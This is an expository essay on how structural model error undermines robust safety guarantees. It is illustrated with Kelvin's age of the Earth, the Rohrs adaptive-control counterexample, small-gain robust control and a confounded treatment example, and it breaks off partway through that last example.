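# Parametric and structural error in world models used for safety guarantees

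## World models, uncertainty sets and two kinds of model error

A proof that an aircraft, a drug pump or a piece of software will stay safe relies on a mathematical model of the device and its surroundings, and that model may be wrong. The standard defence among control engineers and computer scientists is to specify a set of models and prove that the system stays safe under every one of them. They call such a result robust.

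The defence works well against parametric error, in which a model has the right form but the wrong numerical values. Structural error is harder to guard against, because the true system has variables, causal links or mechanisms that no choice of the model's parameters can reproduce. The collection can therefore be very wide and still leave out the real world. This problem has a long history in science and engineering, and it has come up again in AI safety, where some researchers hope to prove numerical limits on the harm that an AI system can do.

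### The form of a robust guarantee

A world model is a mathematical description of how a system's actions affect the outcomes that matter for safety. A safety specification is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable, written in the variables of the world model. Both terms follow *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which calls for AI systems to come with a proof that they meet such a specification relative to such a model. Elsewhere in AI research, "world model" often means, more loosely, an internal representation that a learning system uses to predict what comes next. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) observes that such models often omit operating assumptions, uncertainty bounds and causal dependencies, although safety claims depend on them.

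Much of the theory uses a simple world model called a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a list of states, a list of actions and, for each state and action, a probability for every possible next state. The usual toy example is a robot on a grid, where the cells are the states and the moves are the actions. The action "go right" might succeed with probability 0.9 and leave the robot in place with probability 0.1. A specification for this robot might be "never enter the cell with the stairs".

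Nobody knows the 0.9 exactly. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the subject, therefore replaces the single table of probabilities with an uncertainty set, which contains all the transition probabilities that are plausible given the data, for instance all those within a small distance of the estimate. In general an uncertainty set U is the declared collection of models for all of which a guarantee must hold, and a robust guarantee has this form:

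> For every model M in U, the probability of a violation under M is at most δ.

Here δ is the risk the designers will tolerate, say one in a thousand. To establish the guarantee, it is enough to check that the largest violation probability under any member of U does not exceed δ.

A robust guarantee is conditional on the true system, M*, belonging to the uncertainty set U. If it does, the real probability of a violation is at most δ. Otherwise, the proof gives no bound, and the real probability may be below δ or close to 1. For systems that unfold over time, *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) makes this condition precise. After every history that can occur in the real system, the true probabilities of the next observation must lie in the set that the model admits for that history.

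When the set comes from data, one can attach a confidence level to the condition. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) does this by computing an interval for each unknown expression in the model and dividing a small allowed probability of error, say 5 per cent, equally among the intervals. With probability at least 95 per cent, all the intervals then contain the true values simultaneously, and when they do, the worst case over the set is a valid bound on what the real system will do. The theorem is sound, but the 95 per cent accounts only for sampling error. The calculation assumes that the real system has the model's form, so that true parameter values exist, and it leaves out the chance that this form is wrong.

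### Kelvin's age of the Earth

A famous wrong answer from nineteenth-century physics separates the two kinds of error unusually well, because later scientists could check both the numbers and the form. William Thomson, in *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth*, a paper that he read in Edinburgh in 1862, long before he became Lord Kelvin, estimated how long ago the Earth had solidified. His model was a body of solid rock that began at one high temperature T₀ throughout, with a surface that has stayed cold ever since. Heat moves outward through the rock by conduction alone. As time passes the cooled outer layer thickens, and the rise of temperature with depth becomes gentler. Joseph Fourier's theory of heat gives the gradient at the surface after a time t as

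G = T₀ / √(π κ t),

where κ is the thermal diffusivity of rock, a measure of how fast temperature differences even out in it. An Earth four times as old has half the gradient. Miners and well-borers had measured the gradient, so Thomson could turn the formula round and solve for the age:

t = T₀² / (π κ G²).

Thomson used a melting temperature for rock, T₀, of 7,000 °F (about 3,900 °C), a temperature gradient, G, of 1 °F per 50 feet of depth (about 0.0365 °C per metre), and a diffusivity of 400 square feet a year (about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ square metres per second). The ratio T₀/G is then 350,000 feet. Squaring it and dividing by 400π gives about 98 million years, the figure he printed. The rounded metric values give 96 million.

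Thomson treated this result as approximate. Measured gradients ranged from 1 °F in 110 feet to 1 °F in 15, the rocks around Edinburgh differed in how well they conducted heat, and nobody knew how high temperatures changed their thermal properties. *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth* therefore allows "very wide limits" and places the Earth's solidification, very probably, between 20 million and 400 million years ago. In modern terms, Thomson had declared an uncertainty set in which the numbers in the formula varied but the formula stayed the same.

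The Earth is 4.54 billion years old, give or take 50 million, according to *The Age of the Earth*, a page from Southern Methodist University's physics department. The US Geological Survey says the best value comes from the slow change of lead isotopes as uranium decays, with the Earth and meteorites treated as parts of one evolving system. That is eleven times the top of Thomson's range.

No plausible widening of the ranges would have fixed the calculation. The calculated age grows with the square of the starting temperature, so raising it from 98 million years to 4.54 billion by temperature alone requires multiplying T₀ by √46, or about 6.8. The Earth would then have started at some 26,500 °C, several times hotter than the surface of the Sun. Even combining the highest melting temperature that Thomson entertained (10,000 °F), the gentlest gradient that anyone had reported and the most favourable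 of the Edinburgh rocks gives only roughly 1.5 billion years, a third of the real age. A starting temperature high enough to give the right age would still leave the model wrong about the Earth's interior in every other respect.

Better measurements moved Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age further from the truth. In *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth* (1895), he used new laboratory results on diabase, a rock like basalt, which melts below 1,200 °C. That correction alone would have cut his estimate to a little under 10 million years. After allowing for the effect of pressure on melting, he got a figure close to the 24 million years that the geologist Clarence King had already derived. By 1899, his critic Thomas Chamberlin reported, Kelvin had narrowed his range to between 20 and 40 million years, and probably much nearer 20. Four decades of data had shrunk the uncertainty set to a small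 fraction of its original width, but it had never contained the true age. *John Perry's Neglected Critique of Kelvin's Age for the Earth* (England, Molnar and Richter, 2007) shows that even with today's values, the same formula gives only 24 to 96 million years.

Kelvin also had what looked like independent confirmation. He had calculated that the energy released when the Sun's matter fell together could keep it shining for no more than 100 million years, and this agreement made him more confident. But the Sun runs on nuclear fusion, which nobody knew about then, so the two calculations had agreed because each left out a mechanism.

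#### Perry's objection

Kelvin's model of the Earth left out convection, the transport of heat by moving material. John Perry, an engineer who had once been Kelvin's assistant, pointed this out in the journal *Nature* in 1895. He thought it hopeless to look for a mistake in Kelvin's arithmetic, so he examined the assumptions. If only a thin outer lid of the Earth conducts heat and the interior is fluid enough to stay mixed, heat from the whole planet can reach the surface, rather than only heat from the outermost hundred kilometres or so, as in Kelvin's model. The lid then stays the same thickness, and the temperature gradient stays steep for a very long time.

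Heat leaves through the lid at a rate proportional to the interior temperature divided by the lid's thickness L, and the interior cools by that loss. Its temperature therefore decays exponentially, with a time constant of RL/3κ, where R is the Earth's radius and κ is the thermal diffusivity. The time constant is about 3 billion years for a lid of 50 kilometres and about 6 billion for one of 100 kilometres. England, Molnar and Richter find that, on this model, the heat now flowing out of the Earth is consistent with any age up to about 2 billion years. American Scientist's *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (2007), a plainer account of the same history, puts the limit at 2 or 3 billion. Perry's calculation removed the reason for believing that the Earth was young, though it did not yield the modern age.

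Kelvin understood convection well and had grounds for leaving it out. His 1862 paper describes the currents that must have mixed the Earth while it was molten, but he thought they had stopped, because his study of the tides showed that the planet was as rigid as steel. Perry replied that rock might be rigid against a tide and still flow over a billion years, like the cobbler's wax that Kelvin himself liked to use to demonstrate how a solid can slowly yield. The evidence for rigidity was good, but it came from processes that last hours, and Kelvin applied it to one that lasts far longer. His published answer to Perry discusses at length whether rocks conduct heat better when hot, which is a question about a parameter, and does not address the flow of the mantle.

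Radioactivity mattered because it gave geologists a way to date rocks. The heat it produces barely changes Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age, though many textbooks say that this heat, which Kelvin had not known about, refuted him. England, Molnar and Richter tested the textbook claim by adding the heat to Kelvin's own equation. Radioactive decay in the Earth produces about 2 × 10¹³ watts, roughly half of all the heat that now escapes, but its sources lie throughout a mantle 2,900 kilometres deep. In 100 million years, conduction brings up heat from only the outer 100 kilometres, about 5 per cent of the mantle's volume. Over the first billion years, this adds a few milliwatts per square metre to the heat flow at the surface, compared with an observed flow of 40 to 80.

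Kelvin's model omitted two mechanisms. One barely affected his answer, but the other, convection, made it badly wrong. Assessing a guarantee therefore requires knowing how far an omission can shift the quantity that the guarantee bounds, as well as knowing that the omission exists. Adding convection corrects Kelvin's error but makes the answer less precise, because surface heat flow then constrains the Earth's age only weakly at best.

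### Four kinds of structural error

Structural errors differ in what they do to a safety argument, and four kinds are worth keeping apart.

| Kind | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing influence | An omitted variable changes the probabilities of outcomes that are in the model. | A side wind, absent from the model, makes a robot's moves to the left fail more often than any model in the set allows. |
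| Wrong causal structure | The model fits observations but mispredicts the effect of an action. | Large fires draw more fire engines and do more damage, so a model fitted to the records predicts that sending fewer engines will reduce the damage. |
| Missing transition | Something that can happen has probability zero in every model in the set. | A set with adjustable odds of slipping into a neighbouring cell contains no model in which the robot slips two cells. |
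| Missing outcome | The harm cannot be expressed in the model's variables at all. | A model that tracks only a robot's position has no way to express toxic smoke from its battery. |

Convection was a missing influence in Kelvin's model of the Earth. The model included both the Earth's age and its temperature gradient, but it left out the flow of rock, which changed the relation between them.

Wrong causal structure is the hardest of the four to detect from data, since by definition the model fits what people have observed. A model can correctly predict which things usually occur together and still be wrong about what happens when someone changes one of them. In Zou's driving example, a predictive model may learn that poor visibility is associated with a higher risk of collision, but a safety engineer needs to know how the risk changes when visibility itself deteriorates or the sensors degrade.

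Even a method designed for robustness can leave out a possible transition. *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (2026) presents a planning algorithm whose uncertainty set contains all distributions within a chosen distance of a nominal one, except those that give positive probability to a state the nominal model gives probability zero. Increasing the distance therefore never adds a new successor state. In the paper's tests of model mismatch, the true probability of a slip differs from the planner's, and the experimenters choose a distance large enough for the uncertainty set to include the true distribution. This is a fair test of robustness to parametric error, but it does not test robustness to structural error.

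Missing transitions and missing outcomes require different repairs. If the model omits the possibility that the robot slips two cells and lands on the stairs, it is enough to add that transition, because the stairs are already a state in the model and the specification already forbids them. But if the model has no variable for smoke, someone must add one and then rewrite the specification to include it. Until then, a proof that the robot is safe can be valid even when people are choking on smoke.

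### Why the distinction depends on the declared family

Whether an error is parametric or structural depends on the declared family of models, and Perry widened the family that Kelvin had used. Unable to compute convection properly, he and the mathematician Oliver Heaviside treated the deep Earth as a solid that conducts heat N times better than the lid. Setting N to 1 gives Kelvin's model. With N around 100 and a lid a few tens of kilometres thick, the heat flow fits an age of billions of years. Modern estimates put the corresponding ratio for the mantle between 30 and 100. Kelvin's mistake was structural in the family he declared, but it becomes parametric in a family that includes N as a parameter, because he then simply had the wrong value of N.

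One can number the structures in any list of alternatives and add the number to the declared family as one more parameter. Whether an error is structural therefore depends on both the real system and the declared family. A proof that is robust over the enlarged family covers every structure on the list.

The distinction between parametric and structural error still matters because the new parameter ranges only over structures that somebody wrote down. In 1862, Thomson considered rivals to his model, discussing slow chemical combustion underground and the French mathematician Poisson's idea that the solar system had once passed through a hotter region of space. He gave reasons for rejecting both, but he did not include flowing solid rock among the rivals. Learning theorists use the term "realizability" for the assumption that the true environment is among the hypotheses under consideration.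 Adding hypotheses makes this assumption more plausible, but not certain.

Including every possible probability table over the model's states in U does not solve the problem either. No missing influence or transition could then put the truth outside U, though U would still omit any harm that the model has no variable for. But U would also contain tables under which the robot goes straight to the stairs whatever action it chooses, so the worst case would be a violation with probability 1. A useful uncertainty set must be broad enough to contain the truth but narrow enough to support a guarantee.

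### Credal sets, upper probability and Knightian uncertainty

One way to choose a point between those extremes is to bound probabilities directly without specifying the mechanisms behind them. A credal set is a closed convex set of probability distributions over a fixed space of outcomes. "Convex" means that if the set contains two distributions, it also contains every weighted average of them. "Closed" means that the set includes its boundary, so a worst case exists.

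A delivery robot crossing a corridor has three possible outcomes: it arrives, it stalls, or it collides with someone. Suppose its designers specify only that the probability of a stall is between 0.05 and 0.15 and the probability of a collision is between 0.01 and 0.04. The set of all distributions that meet these conditions is a credal set, and the probability of arrival within it ranges from 0.81 to 0.94.

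The upper probability of an event is the largest probability that any distribution in the credal set gives it. Here the upper probability of a collision is 0.04, and that of failing to arrive is 0.19. Unlike ordinary probabilities, the upper probabilities of the three separate outcomes (0.94, 0.15 and 0.04) add up to more than 1, because no single distribution attains all three maxima. The robust guarantee requires the probability of a violation to be at most δ under every distribution in the set, which is equivalent to requiring the upper probability of a violation to be at most δ. The robot therefore passes if the designers tolerate a 5 per cent risk of collision and fails if they tolerate only 3 per cent.

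Making the uncertainty set convex does not change the upper probability in this calculation. Suppose the designers had started with two rival structures, one giving collisions a probability of 0.01 and the other 0.04. Including every weighted average of the two would add many distributions, but the upper probability would stay at 0.04 because no average can exceed it.

A Bayesian would instead put weights on the candidate distributions. If the weights were spread evenly over the range for collisions, the average probability would be 0.025, and the robot would pass the 3 per cent test. Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty to which one assigns no probabilities, and the usual way to handle it is to assume the worst case. A credal set can combine the two approaches, since each distribution in it assigns probabilities to outcomes but the distributions themselves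 have no weights. Dalrymple and colleagues ask that a world model handle both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty.

The uncertainty set can also come from data. In *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, Simeone (2026) builds a credal set of all distributions within a given radius of the observed frequencies. The radius is measured in total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, and depends only on the number of outcomes, the number of observations and the chosen confidence level. For three outcomes and 95 per cent confidence, it is about 0.05 after 1,000 crossings and 0.005 after 100,000. Simeone proves that the worst case over the set is safe to plan with whenever the set contains the true distribution, and that a larger set is more likely to contain it but gives a less useful worst-case figure.

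This construction has an advantage over Kelvin's sort of uncertainty set. It includes no theory of why robots collide, so it can cover influences that nobody thought of. If the floor is sometimes wet, the observed frequencies already include the effect, even if the designers never considered wet floors. Even with the hand-made set above, the guarantee still holds on an unsuspected wet floor as long as the probabilities of stalling and colliding stay within their bounds.

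However, Simeone's theorem requires the observations to be independent draws from the same conditions in which the robot will later act. A new floor polish breaks that assumption. The robot itself may also break it if people start walking differently around it, because the old frequencies then no longer give the effect of sending it down the corridor. The credal set also covers only the three listed outcomes, however much data arrives. It gives no upper probability for smoke from the battery, which is not one of them.

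A robust guarantee should be judged by which structural errors its declared set covers, how much that coverage weakens the bound, and what guarantee remains if the true system lies outside the set. Kelvin's range covered no structural error that mattered, and after Perry's criticism his result held only on the condition that the planet was rigid. The robot's designers can cover somewhat more, but they must then accept a bound of 4 per cent on collision risk when their best guess might be 2.5 per cent. If the real risk is 6 per cent, their proof gives no bound on it, and any remaining protection has to come from an argument that does not assume the set was right.

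## Adaptive control and the unmodelled dynamics that destabilised it

An adaptive controller adjusts its own settings while it runs. Engineers developed it in the 1950s for autopilots, because a fast aircraft responds differently across its range of operating conditions and no fixed setting suits them all. By about 1980 they had proofs that such controllers work for whole families of systems with unknown parameter values. The proofs were correct, but in 1982 four researchers showed, with an example small enough to work by hand, that the controllers could go unstable on a system only slightly different from those the proofs covered. At about the same time, another branch of control theory was developing uncertainty sets that do contain this kind of error.

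### The stability proofs

Engineers call the system under control the plant. A plant's output y might respond to an input u according to dy/dt = −ay + bu. Engineers usually abbreviate this equation as the transfer function b/(s + a), in which s stands for differentiation with respect to time. Setting s = jω, where j is the square root of −1, shows how much the plant amplifies and delays a sine wave of frequency ω. The roots of the denominator are the plant's poles, the number of poles is its order, and the plant is stable if every pole has a negative real part.

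Suppose the designer knows that the order is one and that b is positive, but nothing else. The output should follow a reference model, 3/(s + 3), driven by a command r. The controller applies u = −Ky + Lr. If a and b were known, the right gains would be K\* = (3 − a)/b and L\* = 3/b. Since they are not, the controller starts from a guess and corrects it using the error e between the plant's output and the reference model's:

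dK/dt = e y, dL/dt = −e r.

To prove that this works, consider the quantity

V = e² + b(K − K\*)² + b(L − L\*)².

In the derivative of V, the terms containing the unknown gains cancel, leaving dV/dt = −6e². V therefore never rises, so both gains stay bounded, and the error goes to zero for any bounded command. This holds for every a and every positive b. A quantity like V that can only fall is called a Lyapunov function.

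Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, set out the general version, which covers plants of higher order when only the output is measurable. The designer must know the plant's order, its relative degree (the number of poles minus the number of zeros) and the sign of its gain, and the zeros (the roots of the numerator) must be stable. The theorem guarantees that the error converges, but the gains converge to their correct values only if the command also varies enough. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) states the condition on order as a requirement that the plant be in the "model set", which is equivalent to the realizability assumption.

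### The Rohrs counterexample

No physical plant satisfies that requirement exactly, since real plants always contain small delays and fast dynamics that the model leaves out. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1982), in *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, argued that these dynamics, together with the unknown disturbances that reach every plant, made the existing algorithms unsafe to use. The fullest published account is the journal version, *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1985). The designer's model there is 2/(s + 1), and the true plant is

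P(s) = 2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229).

The extra factor has poles at −15 ± 2j, so its effects die away about fifteen times faster than those of the modelled pole. It equals 1 for constant inputs and changes the response at 1 radian per second by only 13 per cent, so a test with slowly varying inputs would barely reveal it.

First hold K fixed. Under the feedback u = −Ky, the model's only pole moves to −(1 + 2K), so the model is stable for every positive K and responds faster as K rises. The true closed loop has its poles at the roots of

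s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458K.

By Routh's test, a cubic with positive coefficients is stable exactly when the product of the two middle coefficients exceeds the last one. Here that means 31 × 259 > 229 + 458K, or K below about 17. At that limit the loop oscillates at √259 ≈ 16.1 radians per second, or roughly two and a half cycles a second.

Widening the ranges for a and b never reveals this limit. Every plant in the family b/(s + a) has its closed-loop pole at −(a + bK). If a is positive, all positive gains are stable. If the range for a includes negative values, the worst case requires K to exceed |a|/b, which is a lower limit on the gain. A designer who widens the parametric set because of doubt is therefore pushed towards higher gain, which destabilises the real plant. A first-order lag delays a sine wave by at most 90 degrees, but feedback must be delayed by 180 degrees to reinforce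 the oscillation it should suppress. No choice of a and b supplies the missing delay. In the terms introduced earlier, the fast poles are a missing influence.

#### How adaptation finds the limit

A fixed gain of 1, the ideal value for the model, would have been safe on the true plant. Rohrs and colleagues started their simulations near that value, at K = 0.65 and L = 1.14, and let the controller adapt.

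| Command r | Disturbance added to the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | none | no instability observed |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | output seems to settle, K drifts, then unstable |
| 0 | constant 3 | output seems to settle, K drifts, then unstable |

The update rule raises or lowers K according to the accumulated product of the error and the output. This moves K in the right direction if the loop's phase lag is less than 90 degrees. At 16.1 radians per second the lag is 180 degrees, so the sign is reversed and the corrections enlarge the error. In the first run the loop diverged while the gains were still well inside the stable range given by a linearised analysis. At 8 radians per second the lag is 133 degrees, but the loop did not diverge when there was no disturbance.

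The other mechanism needs no special frequency, and the last row of the table shows it most simply. With a command of zero the reference output is zero, so the error is the measured output itself and the update rule becomes dK/dt = y². The gain can only go up. If it changes slowly enough for the output to settle, then y = 3/(1 + 2K), and integrating gives

(1 + 2K)³ ≈ 12 + 54t.

K reaches 17 after about 800 seconds. Over that time the measured error falls from 1.3 to less than 0.1, so anyone judging the controller by its error would see steady improvement until K reached the limit. The same drift would be harmless on a truly first-order plant, which is stable at every gain. The failure requires both a disturbance and unmodelled dynamics, and the proof assumed that neither was present.

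Making the disturbance smaller delays instability but does not prevent it. In this calculation, halving the disturbance quadruples the delay. This agrees with Rohrs and colleagues (1983), who found, in an earlier report version, that the time to instability varies inversely with the square of the disturbance remaining at the output. They gave the hum of mains electricity as an example of a disturbance that no designer can exclude.

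Researchers disputed from the start how much this counted against adaptive control, and the claims softened. In 1982 Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers could not use any of the algorithms they had considered with confidence, because instability would set in with high probability. Bernie Cyr and Petar Kokotović then found mistakes in the original simulations, but the corrected simulations still became unstable. By 1985 the conclusion was that instability was likely if engineers implemented the algorithms as published, and that they should use them only with a known stable backup controller or some other safeguard. Such a backup depends on detecting trouble in time, and the falling error in the example shows why monitoring the error, the obvious signal, may not give enough warning.

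### A set that contains unknown dynamics

Gunter Stein, one of the four, had already worked on a different approach with John Doyle. In their paper on multivariable feedback design, Doyle and Stein observe that engineers can often describe errors at low frequency as uncertain parameters, but that some errors at high frequency always remain which they cannot describe that way. Time delays, diffusion and structural resonances all contribute. At high enough frequencies the phase of the real response is completely unknown. Doyle and Stein therefore bound the size of the error at each frequency and say nothing about its cause. With P₀ as the designer's model, the set is

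U = { P₀(1 + WΔ) : Δ stable, ‖Δ‖ ≤ 1 }.

Here ‖Δ‖ is the largest factor by which Δ amplifies a sine wave, over all frequencies. The designer chooses the weight W, and |W(jω)| is the largest relative error allowed at frequency ω. A value of 0.1 allows the model to be wrong by up to 10 per cent at that frequency. Δ can be any stable linear system, of any order, that satisfies the bound.

A guarantee over such a large set sounds hopeless, but it reduces to one inequality. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, prove it for a single loop as follows. The loop is unstable if 1 + P₀(1 + WΔ)K equals zero for some s whose real part is zero or positive. That expression factorises as

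(1 + P₀K)(1 + WTΔ), where T = P₀K/(1 + P₀K).

The first factor has no such zero, because the designer has already made the loop stable for the model. Now suppose that |WT| is below 1 at every frequency. Since |Δ| is at most 1, the product WTΔ is always smaller than 1 in size and can never equal −1, so the second factor cannot vanish either. This is the small-gain condition:

‖WT‖ < 1.

The converse also holds. If |WT| reaches 1 at some frequency, the set contains a Δ with the phase needed to make WTΔ equal −1, and that Δ makes the loop unstable. For this set, the test therefore rejects a controller only when some Δ in the set would destabilise the loop.

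To apply the condition to Rohrs's plant, take W = 2s/(s + 15). This weight allows an error of 13 per cent at 1 radian per second, 100 per cent at about 8.7 and nearly 200 per cent at very high frequencies. The true plant lies in the resulting set, since the error made by leaving out the factor 229/(s² + 30s + 229) never exceeds |W|. For the model under feedback K, T = 2K/(s + 1 + 2K), and a little algebra gives

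‖WT‖ = 2K/(K + 8).

The guarantee therefore holds for every K below 8. At the ideal gain of 1, the left side is only 0.22, which leaves a wide margin. The designer obtained the upper limit on the gain without specifying the missing poles or how many there were.

The test rejects gains between 8 and 17, although the actual plant would be stable at them. Most of this gap arises because W overstates the discrepancy. If W exactly matched the size of the true discrepancy at every frequency, the certified limit would rise to about 17.0, which is practically the real limit, but a designer who knew the discrepancy that well could have included it in the model. The calculation also assumes that K is constant. Keeping an adaptive gain below 8 does not by itself prove stability, because changes in the gain introduce further dynamics.

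#### What the set leaves out, and where the weight comes from

Dahleh and colleagues point out that, with this form of uncertainty, any unstable pole of a plant in the set must already be a pole of the model. The set therefore excludes the plant 2/(s − 0.1), which differs from the model by one number, but may include a plant with a hundred extra stable poles. It also excludes plants with a resonance that peaks above W. Other arrangements of Δ allow the unstable poles to shift, so the designer has to choose which kind of uncertainty to cover. The calculation does not account for harm unrelated to stability, such as an overheating motor.

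The theorem takes W as given. If engineers have a list of possible plants, they can plot the largest relative deviation from the model at each frequency and choose a W that lies above the curve. Dahleh and colleagues do this for an unknown time delay of limited length. Without such a list, W has to come from experiments or experience with similar devices. Doyle and Stein invited readers who doubted that high-frequency errors are large to try a few experiments on physical hardware. The guarantee is still conditional, but the condition is now a bound on the size of an error, which engineers can investigate without knowing what causes the error.

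The lectures include an example in which that caution makes the controller much slower. A motor turns a flexible beam, and the model, 6.28/s², treats the beam as rigid. The first controller responds to a command within a few tenths of a second on this model, but becomes unstable when the bending of the beam is added. Dahleh and colleagues kept the rigid model, treated the bending as an unknown error with a suitable bound, and found that the first controller violated the robustness condition between 3 and 70 radians per second. A second controller met the condition but took minutes to respond.

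### Combining parameters with unknown dynamics

A set of unknown dynamics is a poor description of an unknown number, because its Δ may introduce any phase shift, whereas a wrong value of b in the example changes only the amplification. Most real plants have both kinds of uncertainty, and treating them as one kind discards information.

Suppose b in the example lies between 1 and 3 and the unmodelled dynamics are as before. Together, the two errors can change the response by a relative amount of up to 0.5 + 1.5|W|. If the designer uses this bound as the weight of a single Δ, the small-gain condition certifies gains up to about 2.7. If the designer instead treats b as an unknown real number and applies the condition separately at each value, the worst case is b = 3 and the limit is 16/3, or about 5.3, which is twice as high.

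*Structured Uncertainty in Control System Design* (Doyle, 1985) generalises this with the structured singular value μ. The method collects all the uncertain elements into a matrix Δ with a block for each, using real numbers for parameters and blocks of bounded size for unmodelled dynamics. Let M be the transfer matrix of the rest of the system, from Δ's outputs to its inputs, at one frequency. Then 1/μ(M) is the size of the smallest Δ with that block structure that makes I − MΔ singular, which is the matrix version of 1 + WTΔ = 0. The system is stable for every allowed Δ of size below 1 exactly when μ is at most 1 at all frequencies.

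μ is difficult to compute. For unmodelled dynamics alone, Doyle reports an upper bound that is exact for up to three blocks and was never more than about 15 per cent too high in extensive trials with more. With several real parameters, the bound can be far above μ, so the test may reject a safe controller. μ also makes better use only of the structure the designer has declared, and does not account for a forgotten block.

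### The replies from adaptive control

Specialists in adaptive control mostly kept the adaptation and changed the update rule. The constant disturbance of 3 shows how the main changes work.

A dead zone switches adaptation off while the error is small. With a threshold of 0.5, the drift stops when 3/(1 + 2K) = 0.5, which gives K = 2.5. But the threshold has to match the size of the disturbance. If the constant disturbance were 30, the error would not fall to 0.5 until K was 29.5, far beyond the stable range.

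Leakage adds a term that pulls the gain towards zero, so the rule becomes dK/dt = ey − σK. With σ = 0.1 the gain again settles at 2.5, where the two terms balance. But the leakage term acts even when there is no disturbance, so the controller generally does not track exactly, even on a plant that matches the model. Annaswamy and Fradkov compare such modifications to regularisation in machine learning, which penalises large parameter values.

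Normalisation divides the update by a measure of signal size, so that a large signal cannot change the gain abruptly. On its own it would only slow this drift, because y²/(1 + y²) is still positive, so designers combine it with one of the other changes.

These methods typically guarantee that all signals stay bounded and that the error is proportional to the disturbances and unmodelled dynamics. The older theorem guaranteed zero error, but only for a plant in the family. *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that the guarantees are also no longer global once the analysis includes unmodelled dynamics, so they may depend on where the system starts.

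In a commentary printed after the 1985 paper by Rohrs and colleagues, Karl Åström preferred to attribute the failure to uninformative data. A constant command can determine only one parameter, but the controller was adjusting two. In the example, the settled output equals the command whenever the two gains satisfy L = K + ½, so a disturbance can push the gains along that line until the loop becomes unstable. A sufficiently strong, low-frequency sinusoidal command, which engineers call persistently exciting, determines both gains and stops the drift. If the designer cannot choose the command, Åström suggested monitoring it and adding a test signal or switching adaptation off whenever the data are too poor to learn from.

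This explains the runs with a constant command well, but the first run less well. The command in that run was a constant plus a sine wave, which counts as sufficiently exciting by the usual measure, and it caused the instability. In the introduction to the same paper, Rohrs and colleagues had cautioned that the excitation must be sufficient at low frequencies, where the model is good, and that it may protect against only an extremely small amount of modelling error. So the designer still has to know where the model can be trusted, which is the information W contains.

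A complete answer for Rohrs's original plant took three decades. In *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (2013), Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues describe most earlier responses as qualitative or local, and often dependent on excitation. They use projection, which keeps the adjustable gain within a region fixed in advance, and prove that all signals stay bounded for any command under a class of unmodelled dynamics that includes Rohrs's. *Classical Discrete-Time Adaptive Control Revisited* (2017) connects adaptive and robust control more directly. It first proves bounds on the adaptive loop like those for a linear system, then applies the small-gain theorem to show that the loop tolerates some unmodelled dynamics.

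### Learned controllers

Neural networks can represent friction, slack in gears and other effects that a short list of parameters cannot, so they seem well suited to reducing structural error. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) applies this approach to robot arms. A learned policy proposes torques, and a filter changes any that would violate a condition based on a learned Lyapunov function. A second network models the arm's dynamics, so the protection depends on that model's accuracy.

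Good predictions are not enough to establish such protection. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that low prediction loss does not imply stability, and Rohrs's plant is an example. A network trained on slow movements could learn 2/(s + 1) and predict almost perfectly without revealing the instability near a gain of 17. *Robust Online Control with Model Misspecification* (2021) also cites the fragility Rohrs and colleagues found as a problem for online control, where controllers learn while they operate.

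Some newer designs limit how the controller uses its estimates. *A Robust Task-Level Control Architecture for Learned Dynamical Systems* (2025) puts an 𝓛₁ adaptive controller around a learned model. This controller estimates the discrepancy quickly but passes its correction through a low-pass filter, so the estimate can change fast without driving the plant at the high frequencies where the model is least accurate.

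*Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) gives a theorem that explicitly covers neural-network models. Whatever the network does not capture goes into an unmodelled term, and the adaptive loop remains stable if the size of that term is below a threshold δ₀. A deeper or wider network may make the unmodelled term smaller, but it can also react more sharply to small changes in its inputs, which lowers δ₀. Enlarging the network therefore helps the guarantee only if the unmodelled term shrinks faster than δ₀ does.

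## A treatment model with the wrong causal structure

Control engineers can measure a model's error by driving the system at many frequencies and recording its response. But a hospital that wants to predict the effect of a treatment often has only the records of what its doctors chose to do. If those choices depended on an unrecorded factor that also affects survival (an unobserved confounder), a model can fit the records perfectly and still be wrong about what the treatment does.

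### Two causal graphs that fit the same records

Suppose half of the patients with some disease are severely ill, and the doctors mostly treat the severe ones. The treatment helps both groups.

| Patients | Probability of treatment | Death rate if treated | Death rate if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Mild | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

The records list treatment and death but omit severity. Nine in ten treated patients are severe, so the death rate among the treated is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.365. Among the untreated it is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.15. Treating everyone would give a death rate of 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.225, and treating no one would give 0.35. But anyone who takes the two recorded rates as the effects of treatment will conclude that it more than doubles the risk of death.

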